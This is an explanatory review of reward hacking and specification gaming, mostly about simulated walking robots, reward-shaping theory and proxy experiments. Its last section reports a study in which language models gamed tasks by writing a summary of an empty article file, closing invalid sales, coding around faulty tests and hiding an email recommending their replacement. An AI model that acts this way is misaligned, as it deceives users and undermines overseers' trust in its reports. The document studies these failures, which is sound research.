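At 0.01 metres per second the linear cost is nearly 40 times the loss in the tracking reward, but at 0.2 it is only twice as large. With the linear cost, standing still scores higher than a slow drift as long as drifting gains less than 1.5 points per metre per second. Measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second, but Bora gives no measured speed from before the change, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Slow drift scored almost as well as standing still under the tracking reward, so creeping was a good solution by that measure, though a person standing in front of a real robot would probably not accept it.

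The second fault was in the waist. Bora had copied a set of penalties from a robot that turns using its hips, which removed the penalty on twisting the waist. During training on rough ground, the waist turned to its limit of 45 degrees and stayed there for every step. Yet every statistic in the training log looked better than for the corrected controller. The reward was 27.4, compared with 25.7 for the corrected controller, and the robot fell in 2.8% of cases, compared with 5.3%.

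Bora explains that a joint missing from the reward does not stay in the middle by default. If twisting it further keeps improving the rest of the score, even slightly, the search will keep twisting until the joint hits its stop. A strong enough penalty that grows with the square of the angle can hold the joint short of the stop. Bora eventually went further and trained the controller to match a commanded waist angle, with targets of up to 0.7 radians (40 degrees) either way and a target of zero half the time.

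This case is harder to judge than the drift. Someone who wanted only a robot that stays up on rough ground might prefer the twisted one, which fell about half as often. But it walked with its upper body turned well away from its legs and could not use its waist for anything else. The log recorded neither drawback, so the better numbers were misleading even though they were accurate.

In a third case, the humanoid was supposed to lift one leg by following a reference movement, a list of target joint angles for each moment, but it kept both feet on the ground. The program raised the target height whenever the average error, taken over ten joints and the whole movement, was below 0.25 radians. The lifting hip was the joint that mattered, but its error had little effect on the average. If the hip were wrong by a full turn (6.28 radians) for 30% of the movement, it would add only 6.28 × 0.3 ÷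 10 = 0.19. In the actual run, the hip missed its target by about 1.03 radians (59 degrees), but the logged average was 0.06 to 0.07, so the program raised the target height at all seven checks.

Keeping both feet down also kept the robot from falling. The fault was in the reference movement, which Bora had written by hand. Its lifted pose put the robot's centre of mass 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot holding that pose would topple. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting positions and the exploration, but none produced a lift, because the controller could not follow the reference without falling. Tilting the supporting leg by 20 degrees moved the centre of mass to within 0.02 metres of the foot. When the corrected movement was sent straight to the motors, the other foot stayed off the ground throughout.

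### A robot that hopped or rocked instead of rolling

*Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (Sripada and Warrier, 2025) describes a robot modelled on TARS, the block-shaped machine in the film *Interstellar*. The robot is 25 centimetres tall and weighs about a kilogram. Its four legs stand side by side, and each can swing at the hip and change its length. In the film, TARS walks and can also roll like a wheel. Sripada and Warrier worked out both movements by hand and ran them on the real robot. They then used reinforcement learning in simulation to see what else the body could do.

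The basic reward combined progress towards a heading with a bonus for staying upright, minus penalties for energy use, large actions and pushing joints past their limits. It produced a walk unlike the one Sripada and Warrier had designed. The inner legs mostly hovered for balance, and the outer legs did the stepping. To encourage rolling, they added a reward for angular velocity, the speed at which the body turns.

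Adjusting the rewards never produced proper rolling. When the heading reward dominated, the robot hopped like a frog, twisting towards the goal. When the angular velocity reward dominated, it rocked in place. Sripada and Warrier do not give the formula for the angular velocity reward, but rocking makes sense if the formula ignored the direction of turning. A body that rocks 30 degrees to each side twice a second turns through 240 degrees every second. The real robot, with legs 0.124 metres long, rolled at 0.51 metres per second, or about 236 degrees per second. If the formula did ignore direction, rocking in place would earn about as much for turning as rolling.

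Sripada and Warrier solved this by locking the outer hip joints at 90 degrees, which arranged the legs like the spokes of a wheel. The controller then learned to roll, with a motion close to the one they had calculated. Locking the joints supplied the part of the solution that the search could not find, so the learned rolling is weak evidence about what the search could have discovered by itself.

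Rocking in place was a failure for a robot that was supposed to travel, although it may have been a good way to earn a reward for turning. The frog hop is harder to judge. Sripada and Warrier first describe it as what happened when rolling failed, but they later list a frog hop among the novel gaits that reinforcement learning discovered at low speeds and that their own models did not contain. They had not yet tried any of the learned gaits on the real robot, so we don't know whether the hop would work there.

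## Theory: why search finds loopholes, and which ones

Case reports show that searches exploit loopholes, but not whether this was inevitable. If the score is simple enough, we can work that out with arithmetic before running a search.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a controller to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a distant goal. A reward given only at the goal gives an untrained controller almost nothing to learn from, so they also rewarded progress towards the goal. Because they did not penalise riding away, the controller learned to ride in circles, collecting reward on the half of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

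Suppose the goal is 10 metres away, and the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it moves toward the goal and 0 for each metre it moves away. Riding straight there earns 10 points and ends the trial. A lap that goes 1 metre toward the goal and 1 metre back earns 1 point and can be repeated indefinitely, so 11 laps earn more than reaching the goal. Adding a prize of 100 points at the goal would only raise the number of laps needed to 111.

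Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, which puts a limit on the total. If each metre takes one step and γ is 0.99, the direct ride is worth 9.6 points and endless circling is worth

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99²) = 50.3

Circling is still by far the better choice. It would no longer be better if the prize at the goal were worth more than about 45 points, or if γ were below about 0.93. A designer might choose either number for reasons unrelated to circling.

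A search can find a loophole without any part of the system understanding it. A bicycle that wanders in loops because its controller cannot yet steer already collects some points, and the learning rule makes the commands that earned them more probable. Neither the learning rule nor evolution represents what the designer wanted, or the difference between riding in circles and travelling somewhere. Any search that works well on this score will end in circles, because circles score highest. The rocking of Sripada and Warrier's TARS robot may have the same explanation.

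### A bonus that cannot change the best behaviour

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every situation s. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Moving from situation s to situation s′ then earns

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding a bonus of this form to a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The reason is a cancellation. Over a trial of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

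[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. Of the two terms left, −Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting point. The other is zero if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a trial ends, and it shrinks towards zero in a trial that never ends. The total is therefore the same for every route from the same starting point.

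Without discounting (γ = 1), the bicycle now gains 1 point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses 1 for each metre it moves away from it, so a lap earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the totals from 10 metres away are as follows.

| Behaviour | Reward for progress only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Rides straight to the goal | 9.6 | 10 |
| Circles for ever | 50.3 | 10 |
| Stays put for ever | 0 | 10 |

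The bonus gives the bicycle 0.1 points for each step it stays put, and a lap earns exactly what the bicycle would have earned by waiting. Since all three behaviours collect the same bonus, it doesn't affect which one is best, and any reward at the goal makes the direct ride the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may alter the best behaviour unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

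Under the theorem, adding a potential-based bonus doesn't change which behavior is optimal, whether or not the original reward is a good one. If Sims had added such a bonus, falling over would still have been the towers' best strategy.

The theorem also doesn't cover what happens during learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this with software agents that had to cross a small grid through a single gap, either in a wall or in a line of deadly lava. The agents saw only the squares near them, and the task rewarded them only for reaching the goal. One group also received the same kind of bonus as the bicycle, for straight-line progress with no penalty for retreat. No agent learned the task in any of that group's 20 runs, and the trained agents went round in loops in nearly every trial. An agent collected about 11 points of bonus in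 a trial that ran out of time, while reaching the goal was worth at most 1.

The same distance signal in potential-based form did not produce this failure. On the wall task, all ten runs learned. On the lava task, three of ten runs failed to learn, compared with one of ten without any bonus, and early in training the agents died in 53% of trials with the bonus and 23% without it. The extra deaths occurred because the potential must be zero at the end of a trial but was negative everywhere else. An agent halfway along that stepped into lava therefore received about +0.5 at once, while the best step towards the goal gave about +0.12. The bonuses even out over a whole trial, but an agent that is still moving mostly at random has not learned that yet. A walking robot with a similar bonus would receive the same kind of reward whenever a fall ended its trial.

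A potential based on the shortest route through the gap worked better, raising final success on the lava task from 76% to 93%. But when Khabibullaev and Dandekar narrowed the agents' view, three of ten runs with this potential got stuck in loops on the wall task, which the researchers could not explain. These are small puzzles, so the percentages are weak evidence about walking bodies. The results still show that a bonus can make learning worse even when it leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

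### Why almost every proxy can mislead

In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked a more general question: when is it safe to maximise a proxy at all? They compare two scores, the proxy and the true score that the designer cares about. Writing J for the average total a controller earns, the pair is hackable if there are two controllers A and B with

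J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) < J_true(B)

If no such pair of controllers exists, the proxy is unhackable, and improving it can never make the true score worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. If the proxy also counts the bedroom but still leaves out the kitchen, it is unhackable, because no set of rooms gets a higher proxy score and a lower true score than another.

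This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose robot A always cleans only the attic, while robot B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. On average, A scores 1 on the proxy and B scores 0.9, but the owner values A's work at 1 and B's at 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens generally. If the set of possible controllers contains an open region, meaning some controller together with all slight variations on it, then a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every controller the same score or ranks all controllers exactly as the true score does. They describe each controller by how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. Each score then corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies, and controllers further along that direction score higher. If two scores have different directions, some small step raises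 one and lowers the other, and in an open region every small step is available. Limiting the search to controllers that score close to the maximum, or to controllers that act almost without randomness, does not help, because those sets contain open regions too.

The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Strictly speaking, it doesn't cover a simulated body with continuously varying joint angles, though it is hard to see why finer gradations would make proxies safer. There is also an exception for finite sets of controllers, such as the set of all controllers that never act at random, where a useful-looking unhackable proxy always exists, subject to a minor condition that a later paper added. But the proof constructs this proxy by changing the true score until two controllers that used to score differently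 are tied, so a designer would already need to know the true score to build it this way.

A hackable score may also never be hacked in practice, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition counts any pair of misranked controllers, including ones that no search would find. They remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing score would undervalue this. If the directions of the proxy and the true score are 10 degrees apart, only 1 in 18 of the random small steps that raise the proxy lower the true score, and the steepest step up the proxy achieves 98% of the best possible gain in the true score. Once no steps that raise both remain, further gains in the proxy lower the true score. This fits a pattern that Skalse and colleagues point to in earlier experiments, where the true score rose along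 with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. They also mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot whose score had always allowed a cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator, though it took a better-tuned search to find it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the result from scores to simulators, keeping the score fixed while the physics differs. A simulator is exploitable if one controller beats another in simulation but loses to it in reality. On any set of controllers that contains an open region, every simulator that differs from reality is exploitable unless it ranks all controllers correctly or gives them all the same score. The paper also proves that every case of simulator exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking with the physics held fixed, which supports treating simulator exploits and badly chosen scores as forms of the same problem.

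The same paper offers a weaker guarantee, a limit on how badly a simulator can misrank two controllers. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, the misranking is at most roughly

δ ÷ (1 − γ)²

where δ is the largest error in the probabilities that the simulator assigns to the next situation. At γ = 0.9 this is 100δ, and at γ = 0.99 it is 10,000δ, so a controller that takes ten times as much of the future into account can gain a hundred times as much from the same error. For walkers the guarantee is nearly empty. A physics simulator normally computes one next position rather than a range of probabilities. If the real body ends up anywhere else, however close, δ takes its maximum value of 1, and the limit exceeds any score the controller could earn.

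### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a definition which rules out almost every proxy cannot separate reasonable proxies from absurd ones. In their account, a designer pictures some ordinary behaviour and picks a measure that correlates with success there. Their definition therefore refers to a base policy, a controller that behaves in this ordinary way. A proxy is reasonable if its reward correlates with the true reward (r > 0) over the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a controller optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

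One of their tests is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true aim is a low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when everyone drives normally. Cars trained on the proxy blocked the motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, the cars on the ramps stood still, and the true penalty was about 25 times that of the base policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation seen in normal driving did not cover that situation.

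Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the true result:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. D measures how far the new controller's situations and actions depart from the base policy's, and it grows quickly when the controller spends time in situations that used to be rare. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by 2 standard deviations. If D is 4, the square root is 1.2 and the true score must have improved by at least 1. If D is 25, the square root is 3 and the true score could have fallen. In the traffic task, training with a penalty on D halved the true penalty compared with the base policy. However, Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for the penalty on D and picked the best using the true score, which a designer would not have in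 practice.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition as a less strict alternative to the one by Skalse and colleagues. It suits cases that begin with competent behaviour, such as human driving, but evolved walkers do not begin that way. Most of Reil and Husbands's first networks did not move the body at all, so there was no ordinary walking for distance to correlate with. If the base policy is one of those networks, a somersaulting body is no worse at walking than the baseline and does not count as hacking, though it would if the base policy were a hand-written walker. A penalty on D also keeps the search close to a known gait, so it will not find an unknown one, good or bad.

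### Which loophole the search finds

A score may contain many loopholes, and none of these theorems predicts which one a search will reach. Lehman and colleagues suggest that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than doing what the experimenter wanted. In one of their examples, experimenters tried to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The experimenters had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could score well by doing the opposite of what had been right for the previous object.

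An experiment with robots that steer towards a light shows that "simpler" can have a fairly exact meaning here. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, ran evolution on a population of physical robots that reproduced by exchanging controllers while they carried out their task. In the textbook method, from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, a robot has two light sensors and two wheels, and each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. When the light is to the left, the left sensor speeds up the right wheel and the robot turns left, towards the light. Evolution instead favoured robots that spun. A robot that keeps turning in one direction but changes speed with the light moves in loops that do not quite close, and the leftover movement can carry it to the light. Spinning was unfamiliar, but it was neither a simulator exploit nor specification gaming, because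 the physical robots did reach the light.

Spinning won because it fills a far larger part of the space of possible controllers than the textbook solution does. As an invented example, suppose a controller consists of four numbers. A broad solution works if each number is in the correct half of its range, while a narrow one needs each number to be in the correct tenth. The broad solution then fills 1/16 of the space and the narrow one 1/10,000. A starting population of 50 random controllers has a 96% chance of including at least one with the broad solution, but only a 0.5% chance of including one with the narrow solution. With ten numbers instead of four, the broad region would be nearly ten million times larger than the narrow one.

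Broad regions keep their advantage after the search starts, because random changes to a controller there usually produce another that works, whereas most changes in a narrow region ruin it. Physical robots probably add to this advantage, because no two have identical motors and sensors, and a controller that passes from one robot to another has to tolerate the difference.

An engineer who knows Braitenberg's design starts with similar designs and may never consider a robot that turns all the time. The spinning robot looks clever to that engineer, but it was the easiest solution for the search to find. The engineer's surprise reflects how little of the search space people had explored, not how hard the solution was to find. Sims's falling towers probably looked ingenious for the same reason, although almost any tall, stiff body will fall over.

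This argument suggests a simple test, which is to draw controllers at random and count how many use the trick. Few of the published anecdotes include such a count. If one in sixteen random controllers uses the trick, the search contributed little to finding it, but if none in a million does, the gradual accumulation of small improvements must have contributed a lot.

Research on language models, the programs behind chatbots, suggests the same. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied models trained on the verdicts of a flawed automated judge. A measure called exposure, which accounts for how often a model's answers already ran into each flaw, predicted which flaw the model would end up exploiting better than the judge's overall accuracy did. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the general process as amplification, in which a scoring error that is rare at first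 becomes common once training or selection starts to favour it. Bora's humanoid may have started creeping the same way, with small drifts that were barely penalised.

The size of a region depends on how the designer encodes the controller as well as on the task. If the designer had wired each light sensor to the opposite wheel and let evolution set only the strength of the connections, Braitenberg's solution would fill much of the space and spinning might never appear. Measuring the regions is feasible for a controller with a handful of parameters but becomes very hard for a network with thousands. Selection can also favor a smaller region with higher scores. In Reil and Husbands's search, doing nothing probably filled the largest region, but selection still moved one run in ten out of it and into a stable walk.

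## Controlled experiments: changing the terrain, the reward or the learner

If the ground, the score and the controller's encoding all affect which movement a search finds, changing one while keeping the others fixed should show how much it matters. The anecdotes rarely allow this comparison, but a smaller group of studies deliberately made it.

### Hurdles, gaps and bumpy ground

In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), a DeepMind team asked whether training in varied environments could replace a carefully tuned reward. They suspected that many odd gaits are a kind of overfitting and work only in the setting where the search found them. A shuffle that scores well on a flat floor earns little after the first hurdle, so obstacles increase the difference in reward between a fragile gait and a robust one.

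The team used three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker that could not fall sideways, a four-legged body and a humanoid. Each earned reward mainly for forward speed. For the four-legged body the formula was

reward = forward speed + 0.05 × uprightness − 0.01 × (sum of squared motor commands)

where uprightness is 1 for a level torso and −1 for an upside-down one. The program built a new course for every trial from hurdles, gaps, walls, platforms and rough ground, and the controller received the height of the ground ahead.

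The two-legged walker consistently learned, from different random starts, to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself, leap over gaps and crouch under platforms. Its reward had no terms for these skills, and even included a small penalty for letting the torso stray from 1.2 metres above the feet. Crouching by half a metre lost the walker 0.5 points per step, but each metre per second of forward speed earned it 10 points. Crouching therefore reduced the reward only as much as slowing down by 0.05 metres per second, while a platform in the way would have stopped the walker entirely.

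The team trained some walkers and four-legged bodies on flat ground and others on hurdles. To test robustness, they then changed conditions in ways the controllers could not sense in advance, such as friction, rubble, motor strength and slope. The controllers trained on hurdles tended to keep more of their score, and their advantage was clear in some tests. The team compared representative controllers, not averages over many runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They also found that walkers learned faster when the hurdles rose gradually along the course, because a walker that cannot yet jump has to clear a hurdle by luck before it can learn from the success, and low hurdles make this easier. The team did not claim that varied terrain would be enough by itself.

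Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) found a starker effect of terrain in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*. With the same reward, all ten training runs on perfectly flat ground produced tilted, unstable gaits, while training on slightly bumpy ground produced usable ones. The bumps replaced a reward for lifting the feet, the kind of reward that the DeepWalk robot had satisfied by walking on the edges of its feet. Bumps are harder to get around in that way because a foot that stays low hits them. In both studies, the designers used the ground instead of the reward to influence the gait.

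Few researchers now rely only on varied terrain and a reward for speed. According to *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), most methods add reward terms for stability, regularity, safety, energy use and quality of motion, and some also imitate recorded movements. *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) gives standing, walking and running their own reward terms, including one for putting the feet down at the right point in the walking cycle. Varied terrain is still used, usually in a curriculum that makes the training harder as the robot improves. Researchers also randomise physical properties such as friction during training. Frey and colleagues point out that this makes a controller robust but somewhat reduces its performance, because it learns an average solution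 that does not quite fit any particular robot.

In a case study by Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, a language-model agent under human direction ran more than 70 experiments to teach one simulated four-legged robot to cross rough ground. The agent copied four reward terms from published code, including one for moving diagonal legs together and one for left-right symmetry. When the penalties were too harsh, the robot collapsed at once. With the best configuration, 97% of trials ran to the end. A robot trained with another learning method also had a high survival rate, but it survived by standing still.

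The average reward in these experiments rose about sixteenfold, but this is a poor measure of improvement because the agent kept changing the reward. The error in matching the requested speed is a better measure of performance. It was about 0.26 for the best controller and more than 1.4 for the robot that stood still. A trot learned with this reward is poor evidence that a search can discover trotting, since one of the reward terms describes a trot.

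### What an energy cost does to a gait

Fu and colleagues tried to get gaits without describing them. They trained controllers for the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms, and paid them at each step

reward = 20 × requested speed − 20 × |actual speed − requested speed| − 0.04 × motor power

along with small penalties for drifting sideways and turning. The first term is a bonus for staying up. Motor power is torque times joint speed, so holding a pose costs nothing. A robot that stands still therefore scores exactly zero, because the bonus and the penalty for missing the requested speed cancel. A robot that walks at the requested 0.375 metres per second earns 7.5 points per step before the energy cost. Standing is a safe place for the search to start but not a good place to stay, and the robot did learn to stand still before it learned to walk.

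Fu and colleagues trained a separate controller for each of three speeds, keeping the reward weights on speed and energy the same. At the lowest speed, the robot walked, putting down one foot at a time. At the middle speed, it trotted, moving diagonal legs together. At the highest, it galloped for a few seconds and then settled into a bounce, with all four feet landing at about the same time. The same footfall patterns appeared on the real robot.

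| | Walk | Trot | Bounce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested speed (metres per second) | 0.375 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Energy per metre, learned controller | 30.7 | 41.2 | 90.7 |
| Energy per metre, controller with preset footfalls | 87.0 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Froude number, real robot | 0.059 | 0.316 | 1.110 |
| Froude number, sheep | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Froude number, horses | 0.07 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| Froude number, dogs | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.73 |

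Researchers use the Froude number to compare walkers of different sizes. It is v² ÷ (g × h), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is hip height. Animals with similar shapes tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The animal figures in the table are for the speeds at which the animals change gait, and the robot's figures are closest to those of sheep.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the robot's Froude number depends only on its hip height, about 0.27 metres, and its speed, which the researchers chose. The match at the top speed is also partly luck, since the real robot ran at 1.714 metres per second when commanded to run at 1.5. At the commanded speed, its Froude number would have been about 0.85. The search did produce the order of the gaits, from walk to trot to bounce as speed rises, which is roughly the order in horses and sheep. Three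 speeds are too few to find where the robot would change gait.

Without the energy penalty, every controller tapped its feet on the ground at high frequency, which wastes energy and could burn out a real robot's motors. Even with the penalty, a single controller trained on all speeds learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at speeds where bouncing would have used less energy. Fu and colleagues got smooth changes of gait by first training the three specialists and then training a new controller to imitate them.

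*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) is a careful recent test of how much an energy penalty can do. The team rewarded a simulated four-legged Go2 robot only for matching the requested speed and turning rate and for saving energy. They also gave the controller a map of the nearby ground and set limits on torque, joint speed and tilt. When a robot exceeded a limit, the program reduced its credit for that step and all later ones, as if the trial might have ended there. The team then removed or added one component at a time and trained each main version from 12 random starts. The energy column gives the cost of transport, which is energy used divided by weight times distance.

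| Version | Cost of transport | Terrain level reached | Steps beyond a hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.28 | 3.1 | 0.5% |
| No energy cost | 1.18 | 3.7 | 0.9% |
| No hardware limits | 1.53 | 2.5 | 53% |
| No map of the ground | not measured | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| Added rules for foot contact and time in the air | 0.43 | 2.7 | 0.9% |
| Conventional reward with many terms | 0.64 | 3.0 | 13% |

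The energy penalty changed the gait from bounding to trotting and cut energy use by 76%, although the bounding robot managed harder terrain. Rules for foot movement, which many engineers add to get a natural gait, made the robot less efficient. The energy penalty did not work by itself. Without hardware limits, the robot exploited errors in the simulator and used more energy per metre than the version with no energy penalty. Without the map, it held one leg far out in front to feel for obstacles.

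The complete version trotted at every speed, whereas Fu's robots changed gait. Kordos and colleagues suggest this may be because they penalised power, which is energy per metre times speed, so the penalty was weakest at low speeds, where a walk should have appeared. Another likely reason is that they trained one controller for all speeds. Fu and colleagues also lost one of their three gaits when they did this.

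The weight on energy also matters, and the right weight depends on the robot's body. In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), the AlienGo robot was given an energy weight of 0.5 and sank into a crouch with too little torque to hold itself up. The smaller Go1 had been stable with weights up to 1.0. Kordos and colleagues got an efficient trot on two other robots by scaling the weight with body mass, so the problem may be manageable.

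Minimizing energy does not always determine the gait. Alqaham, Cheng and Gan (2025), in *16 Ways to Gallop*, computed the lowest-energy gallops for the A1 and found no fundamental difference in energy between the two main orders in which the feet can land, rotary and transverse. For simulated human walking, Schumacher and colleagues rewarded speed and penalized effort and pain. According to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found the weights by an extensive search for the closest match to human gait, so a human-like walk from that reward is partly a result of the tuning.

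### When a better search helps and when it hurts

Researchers can also keep the body and the reward and change how the controller learns or acts. Lee, Lee and Ahn (2026), in *Lambda-Hold Control*, did this with a simulated human body moved by 90 muscles. The reward depended on forward speed and sideways drift:

reward = exp(forward speed) × exp(−(sideways speed ÷ 0.1)²)

When the controller set the activity of each muscle directly, the body took a step or two, kicked off hard and dived to the ground, and then learning stalled. The dive resembles Sims's falling towers but has a different cause. Here the score strongly favoured running, and the search failed to find it. At 100 simulation steps per second, a one-second dive at 2 metres per second would score about 740 points, while ten seconds of sprinting at 4.7 metres per second would score about 110,000.

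Lee and colleagues then had the controller set a threshold length for each muscle. A simulated reflex contracted any muscle that was stretched beyond its threshold, and the threshold stayed fixed until a foot landed or left the ground, or a short time had passed. With the same body and reward, the figure learned to sprint at up to 4.7 metres per second, with its legs alternating as a person's do. Random changes to 90 separate muscles mostly cancel out, but changes to the thresholds move muscles that work together, so the search tried a wider range of movements. By a rough count, it visited about seven times as many combinations of joint speeds as the direct controller did.

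Part of the gain came from holding each command for longer. A version that held direct muscle commands in the same way scored about ten times as much as the original, and the reflex version scored more than ten times as much as that. Each method had five runs with different random starts, so luck probably doesn't explain the differences. The reward is simple, but a good deal of design is built into the controller. The reflex comes from a theory of human movement, and tying commands to footfalls assumes that the body will be stepping.

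In that experiment, a better search brought the behaviour closer to what the researchers wanted. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when the score is wrong. They built nine flawed proxies for the true score in four simulated tasks, none of which involved walking: directing traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin and playing the video game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained controllers of different sizes and measured both the proxy and the true score. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

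In five of the nine cases the true score fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell abruptly. In one traffic task, which had the same proxy and true aim as the one Laidlaw and colleagues used, smaller networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp. Tests of only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this change.

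Training time and precision of control also mattered. In Riverraid, longer training on a flawed proxy score first raised the true score and then lowered it. In a traffic task, finer control of the cars' acceleration left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true score. Larger networks did not always lower the true score. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, they flew better and also scored more points in the real game.

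Pan and colleagues' study provides limited evidence about reward hacking in general. They chose the flaws, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards go wrong. They also chose which score counted as true. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" score was the cost of treatment, at 32 cents per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. The larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin and raised the cost of treatment, a result many patients would prefer.

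Only a better-tuned search found the simulated running robot's cartwheel, which suggests that the same thing happens to moving bodies, although nobody seems to have measured it as carefully. Together, the experiments suggest that a stronger search gets closer to whatever scores highest. It will abandon a dive if running scores higher, or a reasonable solution if a loophole does. An odd movement by a weak learner may therefore be a failure to find the intended solution, and searching harder is a way to test whether the score is the cause.

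### Language models that can read the instructions

None of the learners so far could represent what its designers wanted. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) studied learners that can, namely language models trained to work through a problem in text before answering. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want.

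In one setting, the model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The scoring program checks only that each summary exists and has the right length. In another, a sales assistant is $45,000 short of a quota and has one valid sale, worth about $30,000, and several invalid ones that would close the gap. Two settings ask for code that passes a set of tests, one of which is wrong. The others involve a customer service agent that can withhold its rating link from angry customers, an email assistant that can hide a message recommending its replacement, and two kinds of multiple-choice question in which the wrong answer earns more.

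Every leading model tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often. In one run of the article task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring program and wrote a summary of an article that did not exist. Most of the models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models before and after further training that relied on reinforcement learning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs they tested, by 32% to 170%. It rose much more on coding tasks (301% on average) than on the others (43%), perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding problems. Part of the rise may come from greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to cheat. Giving a model more room to reason also raised the rate,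 but only slightly, and the effect differed between settings.

Instructions reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. Telling models to skip any task they could not do cut gaming in the article setting to 7% for Grok and below 3% for the rest. Similar permission had less effect in the coding settings. Telling models not to use the particular trick lowered the overall rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming nearly vanished from the sales setting but fell only modestly in the coding settings, even though the prompt included instructions not to write code around specific tests and to report any test that was wrong.

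Some of what the suite counts as gaming may be a reasonable reading of vague instructions. The standard sales prompt makes the quota the "top priority" and includes only an instruction to "avoid" discounts above 10%, so a model that records a sale at a 21% discount might be weighing one instruction against the other. The coding result is harder to explain this way, because what the user wanted was stated in the prompt and some models still did something else.

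The humanoid that slid along on its hips surely did not understand what its designers wanted, but the sliding does not establish this, though people often argue that it does. Language models can usually explain what a user is asking for, and some game the task even when the prompt spells it out. Dharna and colleagues argue that such failures have not disappeared with modern models and can become worse. Since a system that can state the intention may still game the task, gaming alone is not evidence that understanding is missing. Doing what the designers wanted is not evidence of understanding either. Reil and Husbands's stable walkers did what the researchers wanted, although their controllers understood nothing about it.

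Walkers and language models are only partly comparable. A walker's gaming arises during training, over thousands or millions of trials, and the finished controller usually has no access to its score. The language models in the suite were no longer being trained, and each task came with a description of how it would be scored and sometimes with the scoring program itself. The training that produced a language model is a closer parallel to an evolving walker, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not see that training for the leading models. They could not tell whether the models had learned particular cheats in training or a general style of reasoning that leads to cheating.

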